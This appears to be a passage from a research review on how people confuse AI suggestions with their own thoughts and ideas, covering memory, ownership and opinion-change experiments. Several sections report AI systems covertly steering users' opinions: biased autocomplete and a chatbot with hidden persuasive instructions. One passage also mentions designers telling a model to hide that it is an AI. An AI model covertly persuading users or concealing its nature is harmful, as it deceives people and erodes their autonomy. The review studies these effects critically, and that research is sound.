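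Critics pointed out that participants noticed 73% of the swaps across all trials. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, replied that they had excluded all trials after a participant's first detection because the participant was then looking for swaps. Participants detected 38% of first swaps, even though half of these were mistimed. That is probably the best figure for people who suspect nothing. Someone wearing an AI earbud knows that it talks, so they are more like the participants who were already looking for swaps, who evidently caught most of them.

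The swapped word also had to be something the person might have said. Lind and colleagues chose the Stroop test partly because it offers two possible answers, and they expect people would reject a word that made no sense in context. In their reply, they argue that plausibility matters more than an exact copy of the voice. Zheng, MacDonald and colleagues (2011) found something similar in *Perceiving a Stranger's Voice as Being One's Own*. When they played a stranger's voice in time with a participant's speech, the participant heard it as a modified version of their own. The illusion broke down when the words stopped matching.

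Participants in both experiments made the mistake while speaking, so they had issued a command to speak and expected to hear something. A wearer has no such expectation when an assistant produces a sentence unprompted.

### A virtual body that talks

*Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking* (Banakou and Slater, 2017) describes an experiment in which 36 participants wore virtual reality headsets and saw a virtual body in place of their own, both when they looked down and in a virtual mirror. For five minutes, they watched a ball tap the body while small vibrators tapped their own hands and abdomen. The taps were in time with the ball for half the participants and out of time for the rest. Then, for just over five minutes, the reflection's lips moved to a recording of somebody else saying single Spanish words, such as "casa" and "mesa", while the participants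 sat in silence.

Both groups reported a strong feeling that they were speaking the words. They were less inclined to say that the voice came from inside their head, and less inclined still to say that it was their own, though they were more willing to call it a modified version of their voice. Nothing suggests that they mistook the words for thoughts.

The feeling was equally strong in both groups, so this study alone can't show what produced it. Asking people in a questionnaire whether they felt they were speaking may also encourage them to agree. An earlier experiment by Banakou and Slater provides a better comparison, because the illusion appeared when the virtual body moved in time with the participant and disappeared when it didn't. The virtual body's voice was higher than the participants' own, and those who had the illusion spoke at a higher pitch afterwards. In the 2017 study, where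 participants kept still, their pitch didn't change.

Banakou and Slater had suspected that the brain was preparing commands to speak, but the 2017 results made them doubt this. The participants did not intend to talk, so their brains should not have produced a command or a prediction. They suggest instead that the brain reasons along the lines of "This is my body, it is talking, therefore I must be talking", which fits Wegner's account better. But the illusion needed a body that participants saw from a first-person view and in a mirror, with lips that moved to the words, and an earbud provides none of this.

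### Feeling influenced when nothing is there

People can also make the opposite mistake and see outside influence in something they produced themselves. In *Induced feelings of external influence during instructed imaginations in healthy subjects* (Eckstein, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2022), 60 healthy people pictured a series of objects, such as a balloon, for ten seconds each. After each object, they rated from 1 to 9 how much they felt an outside influence on what they imagined. A third of the conditions used electrodes on the head, with a current the researchers assumed was too weak to affect behaviour. In the others, a stranger in a white coat held eye contact with the participant or touched their hand. The researchers also told participants whether anyone was trying to influence them.

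Participants felt more influence when the electrodes or the stranger was present, even if the researchers had told them that nobody was trying to influence them. Telling them that someone was trying had a larger effect. Eckstein and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people thought of an animal while a magnetic stimulator, which was always off, supposedly put the idea in their heads. What the researchers told people also affected how much influence they felt in that study.

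These participants didn't have delusions, and feeling influenced isn't the same as disowning a thought. As Eckstein and colleagues note, a person could feel that a thought was partly theirs and partly someone else's doing. Full thought insertion is rare. They cite a survey of 31,261 healthy people in which 0.4% reported ever experiencing thought insertion or withdrawal (the sense that someone is taking thoughts away).

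Even so, the results bear on what people should be told about a device. Wearers who know that their earbud speaks in the first person might start to attribute their own ideas to it. A light that shows when the assistant is active could help wearers identify its sentences, but might also make this mistake more common.

### Which cues a device could copy

A developer can copy a person's voice and use filtering or bone conduction to bring the recording closer to what the person hears when they speak aloud, but inner speech may lack the qualities being copied. Wilkinson and Alderson-Day quote a description of the inner voice as often lacking "acoustical properties such as pitch, timbre, and intensity". If a person's inner speech has no particular pitch, even a perfect clone of their voice would not sound like it.

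People also differ in how much inner speech they report and what it is like. Whitford and colleagues (2017) cite an estimate that most people spend at least a quarter of their lives talking silently to themselves. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give reasons to be careful with such figures: questionnaires about inner speech often agree only weakly with one another, and they can conflict with experience sampling, in which a device beeps at random and people report what was in their mind just before. A full sentence spoken into the ear might resemble one wearer's ordinary thinking, but a wearer who seldom thinks in words would have little to confuse it with. A test on a few enthusiastic users could easily miss this difference.

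Content that could plausibly be the wearer's own thought is easier to imitate. An assistant with data on the wearer's goals and the insurance plans on their screen can generate a sentence the wearer might well have thought. It can also deliver the sentence at a relevant moment, as Mirai does when someone reaches for a soda.

The precise timing in these experiments is much harder to achieve outside the laboratory. Whitford's participants produced a syllable on cue, and Lind and colleagues could swap words only because they knew in advance what the participant was about to say. Mirai takes most of a second to process speech and reply. To match a spontaneous thought, a device would have to identify the words before the wearer had finished thinking them. A brain implant might eventually make this possible. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (2025) describes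 an attempt to decode words while people thought freely, for instance about song lyrics, with a decoder trained on words they had said silently on instruction. But a device would also need to decode the right words quickly enough to play them back in time.

A device can't remove the other possible cause, because the wearer knows they put it on. Designers can make the device less noticeable by keeping the hardware small and telling the model never to mention that it is an AI. Wearers may also stop thinking about it after a few weeks, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this.

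An earbud also cannot supply the wearer's own command to speak, or the train of thought that would have led to the sentence. On present evidence, wearers would therefore probably not often experience an unprompted sentence as a thought they were having. But they can supply the command themselves by repeating what the assistant said. A Mirai user who repeats its suggestion to a boss has planned the words, spoken them and heard them in their own voice, and only the idea came from the assistant.

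## Memory experiments on who had the idea, the person or the AI

A Mirai user who repeats the assistant's suggestion to a boss knows at the time where the idea came from, but a week later may remember it as their own. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people mistake each other's ideas for their own. Zindulka and colleagues appear to have run the first systematic test of this mistake with an AI chatbot.

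### How people judge where an idea came from

Most of this research relies on the source monitoring framework set out in *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993). In this framework, people infer where a memory came from using several clues, including its time and place, its meaning, the emotion that went with it, and perceptual detail such as the sound of a voice or the look of a page. They also use their memory of cognitive operations, which are mental work such as searching for an answer or rejecting a bad one. A memory rich in sound and setting probably came from outside, while a memory of mental effort suggests that the person thought of the idea themselves.

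People usually judge quickly whether an idea was their own or the AI's, based on the general character of the memory. They can also check it by reasoning, for example by recalling that they were on a plane that day and couldn't have asked a chatbot. Checking takes effort, so people tend to skip it when they are busy.

If the wearer choosing insurance had spent an hour comparing the plans before the earbud spoke, they would remember working hard on the decision and might later believe they had reached the assistant's conclusion themselves.

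### Claiming other people's ideas

Cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism, is when someone presents another person's idea as their own without realising it. Alan Brown and Dana Murphy designed the standard experiment in 1989, which the psychologist Ronald Kellogg describes in a passage quoted in The Marginalian (2014). Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of a category. Each student then tried to recall their own examples, and finally to think of ones nobody had mentioned. When recalling their own, 75% of participants included at least one that wasn't theirs, and 70% repeated an old example as new.

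These figures overstate how common the mistake was, because they count anyone who made it at least once. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) gives the overall rate as 3 to 9% of cases. Brown and Murphy also required participants to recall as many examples as they had originally given. Hollins, Lange and colleagues point out in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory* (2016) that people may have filled the last spaces with answers they knew were somebody else's.

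People can also mistake a computer's ideas for their own. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. Because the tasks differed, this doesn't show that people claim a computer's ideas more readily than a person's.

How well people remember who had an idea depends heavily on what they do with it after hearing it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, asked students in groups of four to suggest unusual uses for objects such as a brick or a shoe. Right afterwards, the students wrote down three ways to improve some of the ideas, pictured other ideas and rated how effective they would be, and did nothing with the rest. A week later, they tried to recall only their own ideas and could leave blanks if they weren't sure. In a second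 experiment, the students suggested improvements to their university and city instead.

| What students had done with the idea | Share of recalled ideas that were someone else's, object uses | Share of recalled ideas that were someone else's, university and city |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Pictured it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person's use | 36.2% | 41.1% |

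Only 27 students completed the first experiment and 29 the second, but the same researchers had found the effect several times before. In one of their earlier studies, improving ideas twice produced up to 13 times the usual number of false claims.

Perfect and Stark had suspected that people claim an improved idea because they have adapted it to their own lives. For example, someone improving the idea of a brick doorstop might picture it in their own hallway, painted to match. The results for ideas improved for older people's use count against this explanation. The researchers think instead that improving an idea takes the same kind of mental work as having one, so it leaves a similar memory. Their earlier studies ruled out two simpler explanations. Students didn't claim more ideas when they only pictured someone else's improvements, or when they believed judges had rated an idea highly.

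This matters for assistants because users often build on their suggestions. A wearer who hears "I should take the cheaper one" and then works out how to put the monthly saving aside for hospital bills has improved the assistant's idea, and would be more likely to remember it as their own than a wearer who does nothing with it. The second wearer resembles the students who only heard an idea.

There is less evidence that hearing an idea in their own voice leads people to claim it as theirs. In *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism*, Elliman (2009) had students read some of their partner's ideas aloud, predicting that the sound of their own voice would confuse them about whose ideas they were a week later. False claims of ownership rose significantly only when students had improved the ideas. This was a student project with 37 participants, so it could have missed a small effect. *Contexts of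 Cryptomnesia* reports that perceptual similarity influences how often people mistake others' responses for their own, so a cloned voice might still matter.

### Attention to the source, and mistakes in the other direction

Paying attention to where ideas come from reduces some of these errors. Elliman describes 1997 experiments by Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks in which people repeated others' ideas as new more often when they were absorbed in solving a problem or short of time. They did so less often when the researchers told them to monitor the source carefully. *Contexts of Cryptomnesia* also found that distraction affected the error.

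Thinking about where an idea came from helps less once people have worked on it. Perfect and Stark note that improving ideas still led people to falsely claim them, even when researchers asked directly who had thought of each one. In another of their experiments, which Elliman describes, participants could earn money by avoiding plagiarism, but 75% made at least one mistake when recalling their own ideas, and nobody earned the reward. So asking users to think about the source would probably help most with suggestions they barely noticed. It would help less with suggestions they had developed, because they would remember the real effort they had put in.

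People also mistakenly credit their own ideas to others. Researchers had mostly missed this because they only asked participants to recall their own contributions. Hollins and colleagues had pairs of people take turns suggesting ideas, then asked participants to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. Participants listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than the reverse, and this error became more common with delay. An earlier study by Perfect and others found the same pattern for ideas that people left alone, but the opposite for ideas they had improved.

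This counts against the view that people claim ideas mainly out of vanity. It also means that users are making an ordinary mistake when they remember an assistant as having contributed more than it did.

### The AI Memory Gap

Zindulka and colleagues tested 184 adults in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant entered five ideas for each of eight problems, such as reducing plastic waste in the oceans or sharing out the work on a group essay. Each idea was one to three keywords long, and participants then wrote a sentence explaining it.

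A chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini appeared beside the text boxes. For half the problems, participants had to copy and paste their ideas from it and could type only to delete. For the other half, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting. The source of the sentences varied in the same way, so each participant worked in all four combinations of own and AI ideas with own and AI sentences.

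About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences, without the keywords, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea "on my own" or "with AI support", answered the same question about the sentence itself, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Nobody had warned them about a memory test, and fewer than 10% guessed its purpose when the second session began.

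The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model:

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

When participants had written up an AI's idea, they credited themselves with it 62% of the time, a higher error rate than random guessing would have produced. When the AI had written up a participant's idea, the participant credited the AI with it 36% of the time. This resembles the research on improved ideas, since participants tended to claim ideas they had worked on and credit the AI with ideas they hadn't.

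Some of the ideas credited to the AI may have come partly from participants. Participants could type whatever they liked to the chatbot, so someone might have given it a rough idea and pasted in the tidier version it returned. This would count as an AI idea, but the participant would have some reason to answer "on my own". Zindulka and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. They correctly identified the source of barely a third of the AI ideas they had written up, but their average confidence in these answers was 80 out of 100. In the two mixed combinations, participants who felt surer about an idea's source were no more likely to be right. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by about 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. A user's certainty that an idea was their own is therefore little evidence that it was,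 at least if they wrote it up themselves.

### Forgetting the source or inferring it from the sentence

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that using AI impairs memory for sources. When participants wrote up an AI's idea themselves, the odds of a correct answer about who had the idea were 95% lower than when they did everything on their own. But a low score could mean either that people forgot who had the idea or that they favour one answer regardless of what they remember. Someone who always answered "on my own" would be right about all of their own ideas and wrong about all of the AI's, even if they remembered nothing.

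Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. The calculation below is new here and not from Zindulka and colleagues, though it uses their estimates. Let H be the share of AI ideas that people correctly attribute to the AI, and F the share of their own ideas that they wrongly attribute to it. The ability to tell them apart is then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means that people cannot tell the two apart at all. Their leaning towards one answer is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive if they favour "on my own" and negative if they favour the AI.

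| | Person wrote the sentence | AI wrote the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| H, AI ideas attributed to the AI | 0.377 | 0.793 |
| F, own ideas attributed to the AI | 0.076 | 0.360 |
| d′, ability to tell them apart | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| c, leaning towards "on my own" | 0.87 | −0.23 |

Participants could tell their own ideas from the AI's about equally well whoever wrote the sentence. Without a bias toward either answer, they would have been right about 71% of the time when they had written the sentence and 72% when the AI had. But they strongly favoured crediting themselves when they had written it, and slightly favoured crediting the AI when it had. They seem to have inferred who had the idea partly from who wrote the sentence.

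This would also explain why participants did better when the idea and the sentence came from the same source. Someone who credited every idea to the writer of the sentence would always be right in those cases and wrong in the mixed ones. Zindulka and colleagues recommend keeping the AI's role consistent to support memory. If that inference explains the scores, consistency would make people's guesses more accurate without improving their memory.

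The researchers' own model instead assumes that a person who recognises a sentence either remembers who had the idea or guesses. On this model, participants remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they guessed, they chose the AI 43% of the time for ideas and 60% for sentences. The researchers suggest that a bare idea seems self-generated because it feels like a thought, while a fluent sentence seems more like a chatbot's work.

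However, the model uses one guessing rate for all ideas, whoever wrote them up. It therefore implies that people should be right about roughly 65% of AI ideas (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43) in both cases, but the estimates are 38% when the person wrote the sentence and 79% when the AI did. Applied separately to each case, the same model estimates that when the person wrote the sentence, they remembered the source 30% of the time and otherwise guessed "AI" 11% of the time. When the AI wrote it, they remembered 43% of the time and otherwise guessed "AI" 63% of the time.

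Whether memory itself seems to have got worse depends on the model. Signal detection suggests almost no difference, while the guessing model suggests that people remembered somewhat less about ideas they had written up. In both models, the leaning accounts for most of the change. Zindulka and colleagues also tried to model the answers about ideas and sentences together, but couldn't reproduce how closely the two were related. This would be expected if people used their answer about one to answer the other.

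Neither calculation shows how people made the inference. They may have looked at the sentence on the screen, recognised their own style and assumed the idea was theirs too. When the researchers asked about strategies, 58% of participants mentioned writing style, including tone, length and British or American English. But people may also have remembered the effort of writing the sentence and mistaken it for the effort of having the idea, as Perfect and Stark's explanation predicts. That would make both their own ideas and the AI's seem more self-generated, and produce the same change in leaning. Researchers could test this by showing participants only the keywords a week later. If people still claimed the AI's ideas as their own, the style of the sentence couldn't be the reason.

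### From a visible chatbot to a voice in the ear

Participants in this experiment could not have mistaken the chatbot for themselves while using it, because it appeared in a separate panel and they had to copy and paste its words. Copying and pasting also gave them an action to remember, which someone hearing an assistant through an earbud wouldn't have. The source monitoring framework predicts more mistakes about who had an idea when the assistant speaks in the first person and in the wearer's own voice, but none of these experiments tested a system designed to pass for the user's own thinking.

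Other features of the experiment probably made mistakes more likely than in ordinary life. Participants produced 40 ideas in about 75 minutes, switching constantly between working alone and using the chatbot. A person who asks an assistant about health insurance once a year has far less to mix up. Participants also couldn't consult their old chats, whereas the Stream Ring's app keeps a transcript.

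The researchers chose problems that wouldn't provoke strong emotions or seem opinionated. People might remember more clearly who first suggested leaving a job or a marriage, or they might think about the suggestion for weeks and so come to remember it as their own. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger. It also didn't measure whether participants agreed with the ideas, so it can't show whether forgetting an idea's source makes people more likely to believe it.

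### Feeling that a text is "mine"

People can remember that an AI wrote something and still feel that it belongs to them, or remember writing it themselves and feel no attachment to it. What they say publicly about authorship can differ from both their memory and their sense of ownership, as in the AI ghostwriter effect, named by Fiona Draxler and colleagues. Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, note that people in Draxler's research felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, and were more willing to claim authorship when an AI had helped them than when a person had.

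These users knew the source. They may have thought that a machine doesn't need credit, or seen the chatbot as a tool like a spell-checker. But if someone leaves the AI's name off a document a month later, a reader can't tell whether they did so out of habit or because they forgot its role. Asking them may not help, given how confident Zindulka's participants were when they were wrong.

Carrera and colleagues, who interviewed 18 writers who had tried co-writing with AI, also distinguished between ownership of the style, the concept and the effort. A novelist might feel that a chapter is theirs because every sentence sounds like them, even if a chatbot supplied the plot. Someone who had the idea for a report but let the AI write it might feel that the idea is theirs but the wording isn't. An assistant that imitates a user's style could therefore make a text feel more like theirs even if they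 contributed no more to it.

*Who Owns the Text?* describes an experiment in which 176 people each wrote three documents: an email without help, a proposal with generic suggestions from GPT-4o, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", the same model in the role of a writing coach. When participants clicked a button to ask for help, a suggestion of at most one sentence appeared in grey. If they accepted it, it turned black like the rest of the text.

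Half the participants first supplied a writing sample. The software extracted five features of their style and prompted the model to follow them. One participant who submitted a creative piece about gardening received a cover letter suggestion about "nurturing ideas that bloom into pioneering solutions". Participants who gave no sample tended to receive stock phrases about leveraging expertise.

After each task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they felt ownership of the text, responsibility for it, and a personal and emotional connection to it. Their ratings were about one point lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. Imitating people's style raised ownership by 0.43 points overall. That average includes the email, however, where there were no suggestions to personalise. The results for each task are more informative:

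| Task | Difference in ownership with style imitation |
|---|---|
| Email without AI | +0.10 |
| Proposal with generic suggestions | +0.34 |
| Cover letter with "Emma" | +0.86 |

The difference was statistically significant only for the cover letter, where imitation reduced the loss of ownership relative to the email from 1.23 points to 0.47. Imitation may matter most in cover letters because people are describing themselves, but the experiment can't show this, since only the cover letter came with a coach. The small difference for the email suggests that supplying a writing sample didn't by itself make people feel more attached to whatever they wrote.

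People whose style the AI imitated also used more of its text, by about five percentage points on average. They felt more ownership even though they wrote a smaller share of the text. That could be a reasonable response to better suggestions, because a writer who accepts a sentence that says what they meant has good reason to call it theirs.

Style imitation might also affect what people remember. More than half of Zindulka's participants said they used writing style to tell who had written what, and an assistant that imitated their style would remove that clue. *Who Owns the Text?* had no memory test, so it is unclear whether people who received suggestions in their own style could have identified them as the AI's a week later.

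## Experiments on whether unnoticed AI influence changes opinions

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of whether an AI that finishes people's sentences can also change their opinions. In the experiment, 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society, and two-thirds of them received suggestions from GPT-3 that argued for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those who had received favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

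People may have changed their opinions simply because they learned something from the arguments in the suggestions. The researchers also asked people about their earlier opinions only after the writing task, when the AI had already influenced the answers. Several of the researchers worked with Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University on two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, that addressed both problems.

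### Slanted autocomplete

In the first experiment, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests, and could press tab to accept them. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion in a survey that included unrelated topics to hide its purpose.

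People who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without help. They also moved further than people who had read the list, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. But the list and the autocomplete differed in more than one way. People saw the list once, before they started writing, and could skim it, while the suggestions kept coming as they worked out what to say.

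Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. This is surprising, because people who reject an AI's suggestions probably tend to disagree with them, as they did in the 2023 experiment. But they may still have been influenced by suggestions they rejected. For example, someone could read an argument for testing, dislike the wording, and make the same point in their own words.

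For the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view," and the AI completed the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's, while people who wrote without help didn't.

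### What the writers noticed

About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and Dolan reports that most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The first figure may be too high as a measure of how many people missed the slant, because somebody who finds an argument reasonable may agree with the phrase without considering whether the argument is balanced. Jakesch and colleagues used similar wording in 2023, and only 10% of the people who already agreed with their AI noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Some of the people who denied any influence may have been right, since an average shift of half a point doesn't mean that everybody's opinion changed.

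The researchers told some participants in the second experiment about the AI's bias before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. A warning is therefore probably not enough for people to consent to such influence. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings might need to appear alongside the biased suggestions to work.

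Warnings also failed in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), where 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing an AI-assisted paragraph and again before choosing which version they preferred. Even those told that AI might distort their writing in ways they would probably object to endorsed its text as reflecting their views. They may have decided that clearer prose was worth some distortion. The writers accepted an AI's words as their own, but this doesn't show that their opinions changed.

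The *Science Advances* study did not test whether opinions shift because people mistake the AI's words for their own. Participants could see the suggestions appear, and some were warned about them. They mostly failed to notice the slant and its effect on them, rather than the source of the words. By the time they reached the survey, they might have lost track of which arguments were their own, as people did in the memory experiments, but a shift in opinion can't show whether this happened. To find out, researchers could give everyone the same suggestions at the same moments, but keep the AI's words in a different colour for half the participants.

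### Why writing with an AI might change opinions

Williams-Ceci offered Dolan three possible explanations, all from older research on how writing something can change what a person thinks. They predict that different people should move the most:

| Explanation | Why the opinion would move | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | Writers adjust their opinion to match what they have written | People who wrote against a firm opinion |
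| Self-perception | Writers treat the essay as evidence of what they think | People with no settled opinion, especially if they forget which words were the AI's |
| Biased scanning | Arguments for one side come to mind more easily | People who haven't just been asked to think of arguments for the other side |

Self-perception is the explanation most relevant to assistants that sound like the user, because it depends on people taking the words as an expression of their own views. Someone who rereads their essay and thinks "I seem to be against the death penalty" has made a mistake if the AI wrote that part. They have less reason to draw that conclusion if they remember that the AI wrote it.

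The failure of the warnings counts slightly against this explanation. Writers who know that the AI was biased have a reason to discount the essay as evidence of their own opinion. They also have an excuse for writing something they don't believe, which should reduce any dissonance. A warning would reduce the effect of biased scanning less, because knowing why an argument comes to mind doesn't keep it from coming to mind. But biased scanning alone doesn't explain why the autocomplete had a stronger effect than the list, unless people remembered the arguments better when they came across them while writing.

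The opinion shift among people who accepted no suggestions doesn't show which explanation is right either. Biased scanning could most easily explain it, but the other two explanations could also apply if the suggestions led these people to write a more slanted essay in their own words.

Research on self-persuasion gives another reason to care who produces an argument. When people come up with their own arguments, they choose the ones they find most compelling, and *Quick question or intensive inquiry* notes that they are less likely to detect and correct such arguments than information from outside. They also don't feel pushed. An AI's argument might escape scrutiny in the same way if the user mistook it for their own, but it would be less likely to suit them than one they had thought of themselves, unless the AI knew them well.

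### Choice blindness

Research on choice blindness comes closest to testing whether people's opinions can change when they mistake an opinion for their own. In these experiments, researchers trick people into thinking they gave an answer they didn't give. In the original experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes handed them the photo of the other face and asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people detected only 13% of the swaps at the time and often gave detailed reasons for a choice they had never made.

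Wu found much the same when 50 people compared pairs of answers from an AI. Participants picked the better answer and then had to justify their choice, but in a fifth of the trials the next page showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They detected 9% of these swaps. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. However, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them never objected to a swap but described the trick afterwards, so failing to object doesn't prove that someone was fooled.

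People can miss changes even to their political answers, which they care about more than strangers' faces. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered people's replies to a political survey during a Swedish general election so that the answers placed them in the opposite camp. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the false answers had a lasting effect. They recruited people at Lund University, 140 for the first experiment and 232 for the second. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of Swedish schools to the state, on a line from 0 to 100. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with them, two of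 which the tablet had moved across the midpoint of the line. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and half also had to explain them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer that looked wrong.

Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The table shows how often they had crossed from agreeing to disagreeing, or the reverse, since their original answer:

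| | First experiment, minutes later | First experiment, a week later | Second experiment, minutes later | Second experiment, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| Altered, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |

People who accepted a false answer were clearly more likely to change sides, but they had also been less confident in their original opinion, which might have made them easier to sway. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, noticed or not, because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. On average, opinions on altered answers moved 12 to 13 points further towards the false position than opinions on unaltered ones. The estimates imply that about 5 points of this difference remained a week later in the first experiment and 7 in the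 second.

When people accepted an altered answer as their own, their opinions shifted about 50% more at first if they had to explain the answer than if they only had to confirm it, and almost twice as much a week later. Across all the altered answers, including those people corrected, explaining made no statistically significant difference. People who talked longer about an answer they had accepted didn't shift further. Giving reasons seems to strengthen a false belief about one's own opinion, but not in proportion to how much a person says.

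Some of the change may reflect memory rather than belief, since participants filling in the paper survey might have tried to repeat the answer they thought they had given before. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people who overlooked an alteration to one of their answers later changed that answer in a memory questionnaire 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants were weighing two conflicting memories of their past answers, and consider this a reasonable response to strange evidence about oneself.

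In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that altering participants' answers didn't change their voting intentions in Argentina, although it had in Sweden. Participants were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones even when they hadn't detected the alteration, which suggests they had partly registered that something was wrong.

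These experiments resemble the case of a user who remembers an AI's idea as their own. But seeing an answer on one's own questionnaire is much stronger evidence of having held an opinion than hearing a sentence through an earbud. Participants who corrected an answer had seen the same false mark as those who accepted it, yet their opinions hardly changed, so believing that the answer was theirs probably mattered. To confirm this, researchers would have to show some people the false answer as their own and others the same answer as a stranger's, and ask both groups to explain it. People can also persuade themselves of an opinion that they know isn't theirs. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King in which people who argued for a prediction in a role play became more likely to believe it.

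### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Autocomplete and choice blindness experiments direct people's attention to a particular issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead studied people who could use a chatbot for whatever they liked. They built a platform similar to ChatGPT and paid registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, but people in one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

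The researchers measured support for basic income with three questions on a five-point scale:

| | Covert arguments over eight weeks | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

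The covert arguments had a small effect across the three questions combined, but the shift of one percentage point on the $1,500 payment could easily be due to chance. The open conversation had about ten times the effect.

Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of that group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered the subject.

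But rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that the chatbot shifted the opinions of the people it did reach by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The covert arguments were also brief, with sentences mentioning basic income totaling a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

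The influence did not go entirely unnoticed either. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with an ordinary chatbot to say their chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. However, the chatbot's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive rather than only instructing it.

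"Stealth" here means that the chatbot hid its aim. Its users still knew that the sentences came from a chatbot, so this experiment doesn't test source confusion either.

### Why the results differ

The autocomplete experiments and the open conversation about basic income both shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The match may be a coincidence, since the issues and questions were different. But these experiments shared three important features that the covert chatbot experiment lacked: participants had to deal with the issue, they met several arguments about it in one sitting, and they gave their opinions soon afterwards.

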